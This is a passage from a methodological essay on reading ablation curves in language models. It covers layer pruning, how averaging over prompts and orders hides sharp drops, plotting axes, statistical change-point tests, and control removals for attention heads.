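| Loss on web text | A fairly sharp rise to the level of random guessing, at about the same fractions | A slow, linear rise through the same range |

After healing, accuracy dropped sharply while the loss changed smoothly. This matches the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues described, and Gromov and colleagues cite that work when discussing the contrast. Before healing, however, the loss also went through what Gromov and colleagues call a "somewhat sharp(ish)" transition, at the same point as accuracy, so the choice of metric can't fully explain the drop. The results before healing matter more for a study of dependence, because healing, like any retraining, lets the model adapt.

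Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy. Part of the reason may be that healing trained the models on web text and the loss was measured on more of the same text, while accuracy was measured on MMLU's exam questions. The two curves therefore differ in task as well as metric. Measuring the log-probability of the right option on the MMLU questions would separate the effect of the task from that of the metric.

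Results on other tasks also suggest that the metric alone doesn't explain the plateau. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is multiple-choice like MMLU, but accuracy on it fell as soon as any layers were removed. If multiple-choice scoring were enough to produce a plateau, HellaSwag should have had one. Accuracy on the word problems of GSM8K also fell immediately. GSM8K answers involve long written reasoning, so errors might have compounded from token to token. But MMLU still had a plateau when the model wrote out its reasoning there too. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge, but describe their evidence as initial.

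The plateau also depended on which layers were removed. Deleting the deepest layers first, except the final one, soon reduced the unhealed Llama-2-70B to near chance on MMLU, although the test and scoring rule were the same.

### A straight line made of cliffs

Averaging over prompts causes the opposite error, making sudden drops look gradual. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly up to some removal and wrongly from then on. If five more prompts start failing at each of 20 removals, average accuracy falls by 5 percentage points at a time from 100% to zero, even though the model fails abruptly on each prompt.

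Psychologists encountered this problem in learning curves, which plot a group's average performance against practice. William Estes warned in 1956 that an endless variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so the mean's shape generally can't show the shape of any individual's. Gallistel and colleagues showed in 2004 that smooth group curves from several standard animal experiments concealed abrupt, often step-like, improvements in individual animals. The review *Slow or sudden* likewise attributes the view of animal learning as slow and gradual partly to group averaging. *Revisiting Hebb*, from 2026, points out that researchers still use data averaged over participants to infer that people learn gradually through repetition, though such data don't guarantee that anyone did.

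Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the effect with 50 simulated learners. Each guessed at about 50% accuracy until a randomly chosen moment, then jumped to nearly 100%. The group average rose smoothly even though, as Smith and Ell emphasise, no individual learner improved that way.

Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning skills. An exponential curve fitted more than 80% of the individuals better than a power function did, but averaging biased the result towards the power function. A formula that fits an ablation curve averaged over many prompts may therefore not fit the curve for any single prompt.

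### What an ablation curve averages over

Nearly every published ablation curve averages over prompts, and many also average over removal orders, trained copies of a network or tasks.

The toy model's average over all removal orders was smooth, although every order contained a drop. The general case is easy to work out. Suppose a network has N components and a single critical set of m members, and that its score collapses when the last of them goes. The share of orders in which this has happened by step k is

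$$\frac{\binom{k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}} \approx \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

For one indispensable component, the average over all ablation orders falls in a straight line. For a larger critical set of m components, it curves downwards. With half of 144 heads removed, 50% of orders have collapsed if m is 1, 25% if m is 2 and 6% if m is 4. The curve gives some indication of m, but only if there is a single critical set and little else contributes to the loss.

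Averaging over random seeds also hides sudden changes. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the most common accuracy among the trained copies jumped at a certain model size, while the mean changed more gradually because the proportion of copies that succeeded changed gradually. A researcher who trained one copy at each size could have seen either a jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds. If several copies of a network have ablation thresholds at different values of k, averaging over the copies will hide those thresholds too.

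Averaging over tasks can hide sharp drops on individual tasks. The model in the first section collapsed on one task after 200 heads were removed and on another after 400. Its average curve over the two tasks would have two smaller drops, and an average over fifty tasks might just slope downwards.

Overall perplexity is also an average, taken over all the tokens in a text, so it can almost completely hide the loss of one ability. Barez and colleagues give an example from training. Researchers measure how much a model benefits from a long context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly within a narrow stretch of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. An experimenter who suspects that some heads help the model use long contexts should therefore plot both this difference and perplexity against k.

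Averaging over varied questions tends to smooth out sudden drops, so a sharp drop in the average suggests that many questions failed together. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy fell to chance within a narrow range of removals, so questions on many subjects must have failed at nearly the same point. These questions probably depended on something in common, though it may have been only the ability to handle the answer format. That ability separated the two clusters of models when Zhao and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model on MMLU. The models in the lower cluster, with near 0% accuracy, weren't producing valid choices at all.

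Removing components in large batches can make a sudden drop look gradual or a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose removing the 47th component lowers the score from 84 to 20, but the experimenter measures only after 40 and 50 removals. A straight line between the two points suggests a loss of 6.4 points per component. With the 14-head steps in BERT, a dozen small losses could look like one collapse. Smoothing the curve afterwards can also hide sudden changes. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* reports that a moving average over the trials of 20 subjects gave a smooth S-shaped curve that did not show the breaks between sessions.

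### Looking at one prompt at a time

The best way to avoid being misled by these averages is to save the result for every prompt at every step. This takes no extra model runs, since the model has to process the prompts anyway. The experimenter can then plot each prompt separately and record the step at which the model fails on it.

However, if the experimenter scores each prompt as right or wrong, its curve can only jump. In the multiple-choice example, the leads ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6 and each removal cut them all by 0.03, so average accuracy fell by 5 points a step. Average accuracy falls at the same rate for the 100 prompts with real cliffs, and the right-or-wrong curves for single questions also look the same. The two cases differ in how the lead changes, since it shrinks by a constant amount at each step when the damage is gradual but stays nearly level and then collapses when there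 is a real cliff. The individual curves should therefore show log-probabilities, or the gap between the right answer and the next most likely one, with accuracy plotted beside them.

The log-probability of the whole correct answer is also useful for long answers because it is a sum over tokens rather than a product. In the 20-token table, it falls by 0.8, 1.1 and 2.4, so the largest fall is where the chance per token changed most. However, a single token can have too much effect on the total, which falls by more than 20 if that token's probability drops from 0.9 to one in a billion. The number of wrong tokens, or the loss on the worst token, shows whether this has happened.

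A plot of a few hundred separate curves is unreadable, so learning researchers align the curves at the point of change and then average them. In Smith and Ell's simulation, this recovered the jump that the ordinary average had hidden. They also aligned the results of people who had to discover a rule for sorting pictures, and average accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between one block of six trials and the next. For an ablation, the experimenter would find the step at which each prompt's log-probability falls most, call that step zero, and average the curves around it. A real cliff gives a large fall at step zero and little change on either side, even if the threshold differs between prompts.

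Lining up curves can create a jump. Suppose every curve declines by 5 points a step and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 20 falls in such a curve will be about 13 points on average, only because it was selected as the largest. If the curves are lined up at their largest falls, they will show a 13-point drop in the middle of a steady decline. Smith and Ell recognised a version of this problem in their own method, because their rule for locating the change also selected low scores before it and high scores after it. They simulated 676 learners with known jumps of different sizes and found that the distortion was negligible at the accuracies people reached.

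An experimenter comparing removal orders or tasks in an ablation can use a simpler safeguard. They can locate the drop in each curve using half of the test prompts, then measure its size on the other half. A drop created by noise will mostly disappear in the second measurement. For a single prompt, two rewordings of it could serve as the two halves.

Histograms avoid the alignment. At a few values of k around the suspected drop, the experimenter plots the distribution of log-probabilities over the prompts. If each prompt's log-probability declines gradually, one cluster should move down. If each one drops suddenly, there should be a high cluster and a low one, with few prompts in between and more prompts in the low cluster as k grows. Two clusters at a single k don't prove much, because the test may contain easy and hard questions. To show that prompts dropped, the low cluster has to contain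 prompts that were in the high cluster before the removals.

The same plot works for removal orders and for random seeds. When Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of the Qwen model on a mixture with 10% MMLU data, the losses fell into more than one cluster (p < 0.001 in a statistical test for multiple peaks). With 5% MMLU data, the loss revealed clusters among the poorly performing copies that accuracy had hidden. So a continuous measure doesn't always smooth a jump away, and it can reveal one that a cruder score misses.

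If clusters appear, the next step is to find out which prompts belong to each. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method that groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways over time. It found concepts that a model learned abruptly, even though the overall loss curve showed nothing unusual at those points. Grouping prompts by their ablation curves could similarly show whether a gradual decline consists of several abilities failing, each at its own threshold.

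Smaller steps are needed only near the drop. With a fixed removal order, the experimenter can remove BERT's heads 14 at a time, find the interval with the largest fall, then return to the start of that interval and remove its heads one by one. This takes about a dozen extra runs. A second interval is worth examining the same way, because a sharp drop on one group of prompts may be small in the average.

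### Floors, ceilings and axes

A score stops falling when it reaches its floor, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, even if the damage continues. This leveling off makes a steady decline look like a transition between two stable states. The log-probability of the right answer usually keeps changing after accuracy has reached its floor.

A small test set can make low accuracy look like zero. If a damaged model gets 0.6% of answers exactly right, it will score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time. The curve then appears to hit zero several removals too early, which makes the fall look more abrupt than it was. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in reverse with small GPT-3 models, which seemed to lack an ability until they were tested on more questions.

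A ceiling on accuracy can also hide a gradual decline early in the curve. Accuracy stays at or near 100% as long as the model still favors the right answer by a clear margin, even if that margin is shrinking. A plateau on an easy test may therefore reflect the test more than the model. An experimenter who sees a plateau should check whether the log-probabilities are flat too. If they have been declining since the first removal, the components removed early did contribute, and the apparent threshold is only the point where the margin reached zero.

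A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a steady decline look sudden, even when the scoring rule does not. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to zero at a constant 0.1 points per head over 1,000 heads. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000, the left half of the plot covers only about the first 32 heads, over which accuracy falls about 3 points. The remaining 97 points of decline are in the right half, so the steady decline looks like a plateau followed by a collapse. The same happens when an experimenter measures at increasingly wide intervals but spaces the points equally on the plot.

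The choice of vertical axis matters most when the plot shows perplexity. If each of five removals adds 1 to the average loss, perplexity rises from 10 to 27, 74, 201, 546 and then 1,484. On a linear axis, nearly two thirds of the rise occurs at the last removal, although every removal increased the loss equally. On a logarithmic axis, the points form a straight line, because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss.

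A logarithmic axis for accuracy has the opposite drawback. It gives a fall from 1% to 0.01% the same height as a fall from 100% to 1%, so it exaggerates changes that hardly matter to users. It is still useful for checking whether a score that looks like zero is zero. Plotting accuracy on a linear axis, next to a plot of the average loss with k evenly spaced, avoids most of these problems.

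## Testing statistically whether a drop is sharp and where it lies

Even on well-chosen axes, two people can disagree about whether an ablation curve drops or only bends. A statistical test replaces their impressions with a comparison between a curve that jumps and one that doesn't. The methods come from the study of change points, which are positions in a sequence where its level or slope changes. Economists and statisticians developed most of these methods for data ordered in time, whereas an ablation curve is ordered by the number of removals, k.

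### Four candidate shapes

$$\text{line: } a + bk \qquad\qquad \text{step: } a - d\,\mathbf{1}[k \ge \tau]$$

$$\text{kink: } a + bk + g\,(k-\psi)_+ \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } \ell + \frac{h}{1+e^{(k-c)/w}}$$

**1**[k ≥ τ] equals 0 before removal τ and 1 from then on, so a step drops by d in a single removal. The term (k − ψ)₊ is k − ψ where that is positive and 0 elsewhere, so at a kink the slope changes from b to b + g but the level doesn't jump. The sigmoid falls smoothly from ℓ + h to ℓ and is halfway down at k = c. It takes about 4.4w removals to fall from 90% to 10% of its height, so a smaller width w makes the fall steeper, and as w approaches zero the sigmoid becomes a step.

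All four can be fitted by least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between curve and data. For a step, the experimenter tries every possible τ, takes the average score on each side as the two levels, and keeps the τ with the smallest error. *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* (Hidalgo, Lee and Seo, 2017) uses the same search for a more general curve that can jump and change slope at the same point. For a kink, the search must also cover fractional values of ψ. A sigmoid needs a numerical optimiser, preferably run from several starting points. *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal* (2023) includes a link function in its formula for broken-line regression, so the pieces can be straight on another scale, such as the log-odds of a correct answer.

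A model with more parameters usually fits better, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does so with

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + p\ln n$$

where n is the number of points on the curve, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better.

### A smooth curve that passes for a step

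The sigmoid 0.38 + 0.42/(1 + exp((k − 4.5)/0.5)), measured without error at k = 0 to 9, gives the scores 0.800, 0.800, 0.797, 0.780, 0.687, 0.493, 0.400, 0.383, 0.380 and 0.380. The curve is smooth, but the best-fitting step function still puts a drop at the fifth removal, with a level of 0.773 before it and 0.407 from there on.

| Model | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.043 | −50.0 |
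| One kink | 4 | 0.034 | −47.6 |
| Step | 3 | 0.019 | −55.8 |
| Ramp between two levels | 4 | 0.0005 | −89.0 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 0 | no lower limit |

The step has a better BIC than the line by about 6, which usually counts as fairly strong evidence, so an experimenter who compared only these two would report a threshold at k = 5. The step does better because a straight line poorly describes any curve with two flat ends. To support a threshold, the step must also do better than a smooth curve. Here it does much worse than even a crude one, a ramp that stays level, declines in a straight line and levels off again.

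With real data, this comparison can succeed only with enough prompts. The fitted step misses the points at k = 4 and k = 5 by 0.086 each. If each score is the accuracy on 100 prompts, its standard error at those points is about 0.05, so neither miss is large enough to rule out a true step. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error is 0.01, and each miss is more than eight standard errors.

BIC is only approximate for step functions. Its usual derivation assumes that the fit changes smoothly with every parameter, but the fit stays constant as τ moves between two whole numbers and changes abruptly when τ passes one. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) derives criteria for step functions to replace the standard ones.

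### Sharp relative to the spacing

If the experimenter measures the same sigmoid only at every third removal, the scores are 0.800, 0.780, 0.400 and 0.380. About 90% of the drop falls between the second and third scores, and no test could distinguish these four numbers from a step with a little error.

Kaddoura (2026) points out in *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* that when an economic relationship changes over time, the data can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous movement between two neighbouring dates, because there are no observations between them. Whether a change counts as abrupt therefore depends on how often the data were observed. For the same reason, his kink model can reproduce a level break exactly by using two consecutive kinks, with a slope of zero before the first, a slope equal to the size of the break between them, and a slope of zero after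 the second.

He locates kinks through second differences, which for an ablation curve are

$$\Delta^2 P(k) = P(k+1) - 2P(k) + P(k-1)$$

Second differences are zero where the curve is straight. The scores 90, 90, 90, 80, 70, 60 have one kink, and their second differences are 0, −10, 0, 0. The scores 90, 90, 90, 20, 20, 20 have a step, which gives second differences of 0, −70, 70, 0, with a pair of equal size and opposite sign. Second differences taken directly from a noisy curve are unreliable, because independent errors with standard deviation σ in the scores give each second difference an error of about 2.4σ. Kaddoura instead fits the whole curve with a penalty that pushes most second differences to exactly zero.

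In an ablation, unlike with economic data, the experimenter can often measure extra points between the existing ones. Between removals 46 and 47, for example, they can reduce component 47 to three quarters, half or a quarter of its output. They can also remove a head one neuron at a time. A drop that happens within one removal may turn out to be gradual when measured in these smaller steps, so a report should state whether it claims that the drop is still sharp at the finer scale or only that it happens within one removal.

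For drops within one removal, a convenient measure is the share of the total drop that occurs in the largest single step. For a sigmoid of width w centred midway between two measured points, that share is tanh(1/(4w)). In the worked example, w is 0.5 and the share is 46%. If a drop counts as sharp only when more than half of it occurs in one removal, w must be below about 0.455.

### Breaks chosen after looking at the data

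The textbook way to compare a straight line with a broken line is the F-test, which divides the improvement in fit per extra parameter by the remaining error per degree of freedom. The test works if the experimenter chose the location of the break before seeing the curve. Usually the experimenter instead picks the location where a break most improves the fit, which makes the F-statistic the largest of several, one for each possible location. With nine possible locations and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, there would be at least one false alarm 37% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests use the same data and are correlated, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

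There is also a theoretical obstacle. If the slope never changes, the location of the change has no meaning, whereas standard theory assumes that every parameter has a true value even when the null hypothesis holds. Robert Davies dealt with this problem in 1977 and 1987, and Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his results to linear models whose error variance is unknown. His test uses a statistic S(ψ) that follows a standard normal distribution for any fixed ψ when there is no break. The chance that its maximum over all locations reaches M is then at most about

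$$\Phi(-M) + \frac{V e^{-M^2/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}}$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and V is the sum of the absolute changes in S from each candidate location to the next. If M = 2.2, the first term alone gives 0.014, which is the p-value without correcting for the search. With V = 3, the bound is 0.067, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

*Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) combines the Davies test with Vito Muggeo's method of segmented regression to check whether the relation between the period and brightness of pulsating stars bends. Muggeo's method starts from a guess for ψ, the location of the break, and improves it through a series of ordinary regressions. The fit always returns a break, so the Davies test is needed to check whether the two segments really differ. Both are available in the free software package segmented, and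 an experimenter could apply them to an ablation curve with almost no changes except to the assumption about errors.

Other tests compare the maximum directly with how large it gets by chance. Donald Andrews did this in 1993 for a single break at an unknown place. In threshold models, the theoretical distribution depends on the data, so Bruce Hansen simulated it in 1996. *Threshold Regression for Fixed-T Panel Data with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) does the same by generating many artificial datasets, searching each for its best threshold, and using the share whose maximum exceeds the observed one as the p-value. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (2024) offers a fast approximation for a likelihood-ratio version, whose exact distribution it calls extremely challenging to derive. Andrews and Ploberger developed alternatives to the maximum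 in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative* (1994). They derived tests with the best weighted average power, because the classical optimality results don't hold here.

Andrews's test leaves out both ends of the sequence because, as *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015) explains, the maximum would otherwise grow without limit even when there is no break. This is a problem for ablation studies that stop at the collapse. Qin and colleagues ended their search for critical neurons as soon as perplexity had risen tenfold, so in most of their models the drop comes at the last point of the curve. With nothing measured afterwards, a step looks the same as the beginning of a steep slope. Continuing for five or ten removals after the collapse would show which it is.

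### Jump or kink

A significant result from any of these tests shows only that something changes. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing Continuity*, point out that tests for a break can't distinguish a jump from a kink, and they provide a test that does. Written for an ablation curve, their model is

$$P(k) = a + bk + (\delta_0 + \delta_1 k)\,\mathbf{1}[k \ge \tau] + \text{error}$$

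At τ the level changes by δ₀ + δ₁τ. If that sum is zero and δ₁ isn't, the two lines meet and the curve has a kink. The experimenter fits the model twice, once freely and once with the lines forced to meet, and calculates

$$T = n\,\frac{\text{RSS}_{\text{kink}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{free}}}{\text{RSS}_{\text{free}}}$$

A large T favours a jump. To judge whether T is large enough to reject a kink, Hidalgo and colleagues simulate data that contain a kink but no jump. They multiply each residual from the free fit by a random number with mean zero and variance one, then add the results to the fitted kink curve. They repeat this many times, refitting both versions each time, and count how often T reaches the observed value. The test rejected the kink in favour of a jump on a long series of American data on public debt and economic growth, to which Hansen had fitted a kink in 2017.

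Whether the threshold is a jump or a kink also affects how precisely it can be located. Halving the error in τ takes about twice as much data if there is a jump. If there is a kink, it takes four times as much when the fit assumes a kink and eight times as much when it doesn't. No method can improve on this eightfold increase in the worst case unless the kind of threshold is known.

These rates apply as more points are measured around the threshold. Using more prompts in an ablation makes each point more accurate but adds no points between two removals. The test can still compare two fits, but it can't add to what the measurements show about what happens within a single removal.

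For the interval around τ, Hidalgo, Lee and Seo recommend testing each possible location separately and keeping those the data don't reject. The statistic for location γ is

$$\text{QLR}(\gamma) = n\,\frac{\text{RSS}(\gamma) - \text{RSS}(\hat\tau)}{\text{RSS}(\hat\tau)}$$

where τ̂ is the best location. If the errors have constant variance and the sample is large, a 95% interval contains every γ with a QLR below 7.35. Small samples do worse. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true threshold 82% of the time when they used the large-sample formula, and 83% when simulation supplied the critical values. With 500 observations the figures were 86% and 91%. Many ablation curves have far fewer than 100 points.

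A narrow interval for the step's location is also weak evidence that the drop is sharp. In the worked example, moving the step by one removal in either direction raises the squared error from 0.019 to 0.075, so QLR is about 30 and the 95% interval contains only k = 5, even though the curve has no real step. The interval is worth reporting only after the step model has outperformed the smooth alternatives.

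### More than one drop

A model that loses several abilities in turn may have several drops. Trying every combination of locations soon takes a lot of computation. A curve for BERT's 144 heads has 145 points, and three breaks can fall among them in 487,344 ways. But many of these combinations share the same stretches of curve, and there are only 10,585 different stretches. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a method that fits each stretch at most once and still finds the combination with the best overall fit.

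Deciding how many breaks to allow is harder. If every candidate consists of flat pieces, a steady decline will be fitted as a series of steps. Suppose a score falls by exactly the same amount at each of 100 points, with almost no noise. Apart from the trivial fit with one level per point, BIC selects between 20 and 25 flat pieces, although a single sloping line fits perfectly. Letting the pieces slope prevents this mistake. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* also considers sloping pieces, for one break.

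### Points that share prompts and components

All the calculations so far treat the errors at different points as independent. An ablation curve violates this in two ways.

The same prompts usually supply the score at every k. Suppose each prompt fails at some removal and stays failed, and that accuracy would be 60% at one point and 50% at a later one if the experimenter could test every possible prompt. A sample with too many easy prompts will then score too high at both points. The correlation between the two errors is

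$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.82$$

This makes a single fall easier to measure. With 100 prompts, the 10-point fall between the two measurements has a standard error of 3 points, because most of the error cancels in the subtraction. The formula for independent samples would give 7 points.

Correlated errors make comparisons between longer stretches of the curve less precise. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8 that decays geometrically with distance, the average over a long stretch has about nine times the variance it would have with independent errors. A test that ignores this uses a standard error about a third of the correct size, so it will detect bends and changes of level that come from the choice of prompts.

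The points on the curve also share removed components, because a component removed at one point stays removed at all later ones. Suppose every component in a model contributes independently to the score, half of them 1 point and half 3. Removing them in random order lowers the score by 2 points per step on average. But if several 3-point components are removed early by chance, the curve falls below the straight line given by this average and stays there until enough 1-point components are removed to bring it back. In a large model, the typical distance from the line is about 4 points after 16 removals, and the distances after 16 and 17 removals have a correlation of 0.97. A test designed for independent errors is likely to mistake such a slow drift for a break.

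With fixed replacement values, a model gives the same output for the same prompt, so a repeat with the same prompts and the same order reproduces the curve exactly. The drift is therefore not measurement error in the ordinary sense, and the bend is a real feature of that order. But it would be false to conclude that a critical set causes the bend.

Statisticians have started to relax the assumption that observations are independent. Cai, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Distributional change point analysis*, note that calibration based on independence does not apply directly when the dependence between observations changes along the sequence. They instead calibrate with a simulation that multiplies local differences in the data by random numbers, which preserves the dependence. They apply the method to recordings of neural activity.

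Shuffling the points, a popular way to calibrate a test, doesn't suit an ablation curve. *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data* (Hudecová and Kirch, 2025) uses shuffling to test for both abrupt and gradual changes in short sequences, which is valid if all orderings of the data are equally likely when nothing changes. *MOPED* (McGonigle, Pawley and colleagues, 2025) also uses shuffling and assumes independent observations. Early points on an ablation curve are higher than late ones even when the decline is steady, so a shuffled curve doesn't show what a gradual decline looks like.

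### A procedure for one curve

Resampling prompts is better than resampling points on the curve, because only the prompts are roughly independent of each other. The proposed procedure below combines the remedies above, but nobody has yet established how well it performs on ablation curves. It starts from a table with one row per prompt and one column per value of k, containing a continuous score such as the log-probability of the right answer.

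1. **Fix the definitions.** Before looking at the curve, choose the range of k to search, the share of the drop that must fall in one step for it to count as sharp, and the smallest drop that would matter. Continue the ablation well past the expected collapse.

2. **Fit the candidates.** Fit a line, a kink, a step with sloping sides and a sigmoid to the average curve. Restrict the sigmoid's width to values that count as gradual, such as w ≥ 0.455. Without a limit it can imitate a step, and a real step could never beat it.

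3. **Resample the prompts.** Draw as many rows from the table as it contains, with replacement, keeping each prompt's whole row together. Average them, refit the step and record its location and size. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded values gives a simple interval for each quantity. If several prompts are rewordings of one question, draw the whole group together, and for perplexity draw documents instead of tokens. None of this requires running the model again.

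4. **Redraw the order.** If the order was random, run the ablation in perhaps 20 random orders. If a ranking determined it, compute the ranking again from new samples of data. This does need more model runs. Report the variation between orders separately from the interval for a single order.

5. **Simulate from the best smooth curve.** Let f̂(k) be the best-fitting curve from step 2 that counts as gradual, y_i(k) the score of prompt i, P(k) the average over all N prompts, and η_i a random sign, +1 or −1, drawn once per prompt. An artificial curve without a sharp drop is then

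$$P^*(k) = \hat f(k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i\,\big[y_i(k) - P(k)\big]$$

Using the same sign for a prompt's whole row gives the artificial errors the same correlations across k as the real ones. For the observed curve and for each of M artificial ones, calculate how much the squared error falls when a jump at the best location is added to the smooth curve, refitting everything each time. As McGonigle and colleagues do for their own statistic, take

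$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of artificial curves with at least as large a fall}}{M+1}$$

With M = 999 and 12 such curves, p is 0.013. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which a finite number of simulations couldn't justify.

Selecting the largest fall still exaggerates the size from step 3, which the split of prompts described in the previous section corrects.

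The simulation in step 5 includes variation between prompts but not uneven effects of individual components, such as the mixture of 1-point and 3-point contributions. A small p-value therefore rules out only one smooth curve plus sampling error, and other gradual curves could still fit. Repeating the test with a second gradual shape, such as a ramp or a curve whose two ends bend at different rates, shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

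### What published studies report

None of the ablation thresholds quoted in the earlier sections seems to have been tested against a smooth curve or reported with an uncertainty interval for its position. The studies used fixed cutoffs, reported where accuracy had halved, or described the curve in words. The p-value of 0.02 in *Thought Anchors* comes from comparing two groups of heads at one value of k, so it doesn't test the shape of the curve. These studies are a small sample of the literature, and others may report such tests or intervals.

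A statistical test would hardly matter for some of these results. In Llama-3.2-1B, the second and third removals each multiplied the rise in loss by between 2 and 8, and the fourth multiplied it by at least 35. A test matters more for BERT and for the models in which Qin and colleagues had to remove 23 to 45 neurons to produce a much smaller rise. Removing BERT's heads in steps of 10% gives only 11 points, too few to distinguish a step from a steep sigmoid unless each point is very accurate.

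### A drop large enough to matter

With enough prompts, every real ablation curve will fail the test in step 5, because no network declines along an exact sigmoid. If removing one component makes 100 of 10,000 prompts fail and repairs none, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.1 points. That drop is highly statistically significant but too small to be a collapse.

Quanz and Dette (2025), in *Practically Significant Change Points in High Dimension*, argue that testing for a change of exactly zero is often the wrong aim. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they always do in some decimal place. Their null hypothesis is instead that the change is no larger than some amount Δ, which the researcher has to justify for each application. Their own test is for long sequences of many variables, but the hypothesis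 applies equally well to a single drop d:

$$H_0: d \le \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d > \Delta$$

Suppose an experimenter decides beforehand that only a loss of more than 10 points in one removal would matter. The fitted drop is 12 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 17. The drop is clearly greater than zero, but the data don't show that it exceeds 10, because the interval extends below 10. (Using the lower end of a 90% interval this way is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level.) With more prompts, the interval might shrink to between 11 and 13, which would show that the drop exceeds 10.

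A sharp drop must also be large compared with the falls around it. The step with sloping sides estimates the jump beyond the surrounding decline, so d in the test should be that excess. In the worked example, the largest fall is 19 points and the falls on either side are 9 points each. The largest fall would pass a 10-point limit on its total size, but it exceeds the falls beside it by only about 10 points and makes up less than half of the whole decline.

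## Control removals that tie the drop to particular components

A drop can be large and sharp even if it depends little on which components the experimenter removed. In the reasoning model from the first section, removing other heads did about three quarters as much damage as removing the "receiver heads". In a control like this, the experimenter removes components that resemble the tested ones in some respect and compares the damage. The more closely the two sets match, the fewer explanations remain for a difference in damage.

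### Four controls and what each excludes

The simplest control, described in the first section, is to remove a random set of the same size or, for a whole curve, to remove components in random order. A random tenth of a model's heads includes about a tenth of the heads that matter, so the baseline is average damage rather than no damage.

A stricter control removes the same number of components from each layer as the tested ablation. Rankings often favour a few layers, and removing 20 heads from one layer may disable it, whereas removing 20 from across the model may do very little. If removing the tested heads does more damage than removing other heads from the same layers, the difference can't be due to depth.

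The tested heads may still be the ones with the largest outputs in their layers, so part of the drop may come from the disturbance of zeroing such large outputs. To control for this, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, match each tested head with one drawn at random from the four heads in the same layer whose outputs are closest in size to its own. The tested heads stay in the pool, so each is its own closest match, and a control for eight heads will include about two of them. This overlap makes the control more damaging than it should be, which makes the test slightly stricter.

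The fourth control tests whether the search found its components by luck. The experimenter shuffles the labels that the search uses, such as which prompts belong to which condition, and repeats the whole selection.

| Control | False conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random set of equal size | These components matter, when any set of that size would do the same damage |
| Same number from each layer | These heads matter, when any heads in those layers would do |
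| Same layers and similar output size | The model needs what these heads compute, when removing any large output would disrupt it as much |
| Selection repeated on shuffled labels | The search found something real, when it would return an equally impressive set for meaningless labels |

### Five rankings in 17 models

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, from September 2026, applied the first of these controls to 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. After three solved examples, the models saw seven words in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth from four options. The 200 questions covered eight patterns, and the intact models answered 63% correctly on average.

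The study ranked every head by five measures. The first is the patching effect, which is how much the probability of the right answer rises when the head's output on a prompt with a scrambled pattern is replaced with its usual output. The second is a concept score, which is high for heads that respond similarly to the same pattern in different words and formats. The third is the similarity between how the head distinguishes the eight patterns and how electrical signals from the front of the scalp distinguished them while people solved the same puzzles. The last two are how closely the head's attention matches a repetition template, which gives more weight to symbols that recur in the sequence, and a novelty template, which gives more weight to the symbol that occurs only once.

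The experimenters zeroed heads cumulatively in each ranked order and in five random orders. At each number of zeroed heads, they subtracted the average accuracy for the random orders from the accuracy for the ranked order, then averaged the differences over the models.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random (points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
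| Highest concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most like brain signals | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Closest to repetition template | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Closest to novelty template | 0.3 or less | – |

The last column gives the share of heads removed when loss beyond random peaks, which is where the two curves are furthest apart. This share isn't a threshold, since loss beyond random is zero both before the first removal and after the last, and so peaks somewhere in between. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing heads in order of patching effect had already lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25% after 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total.

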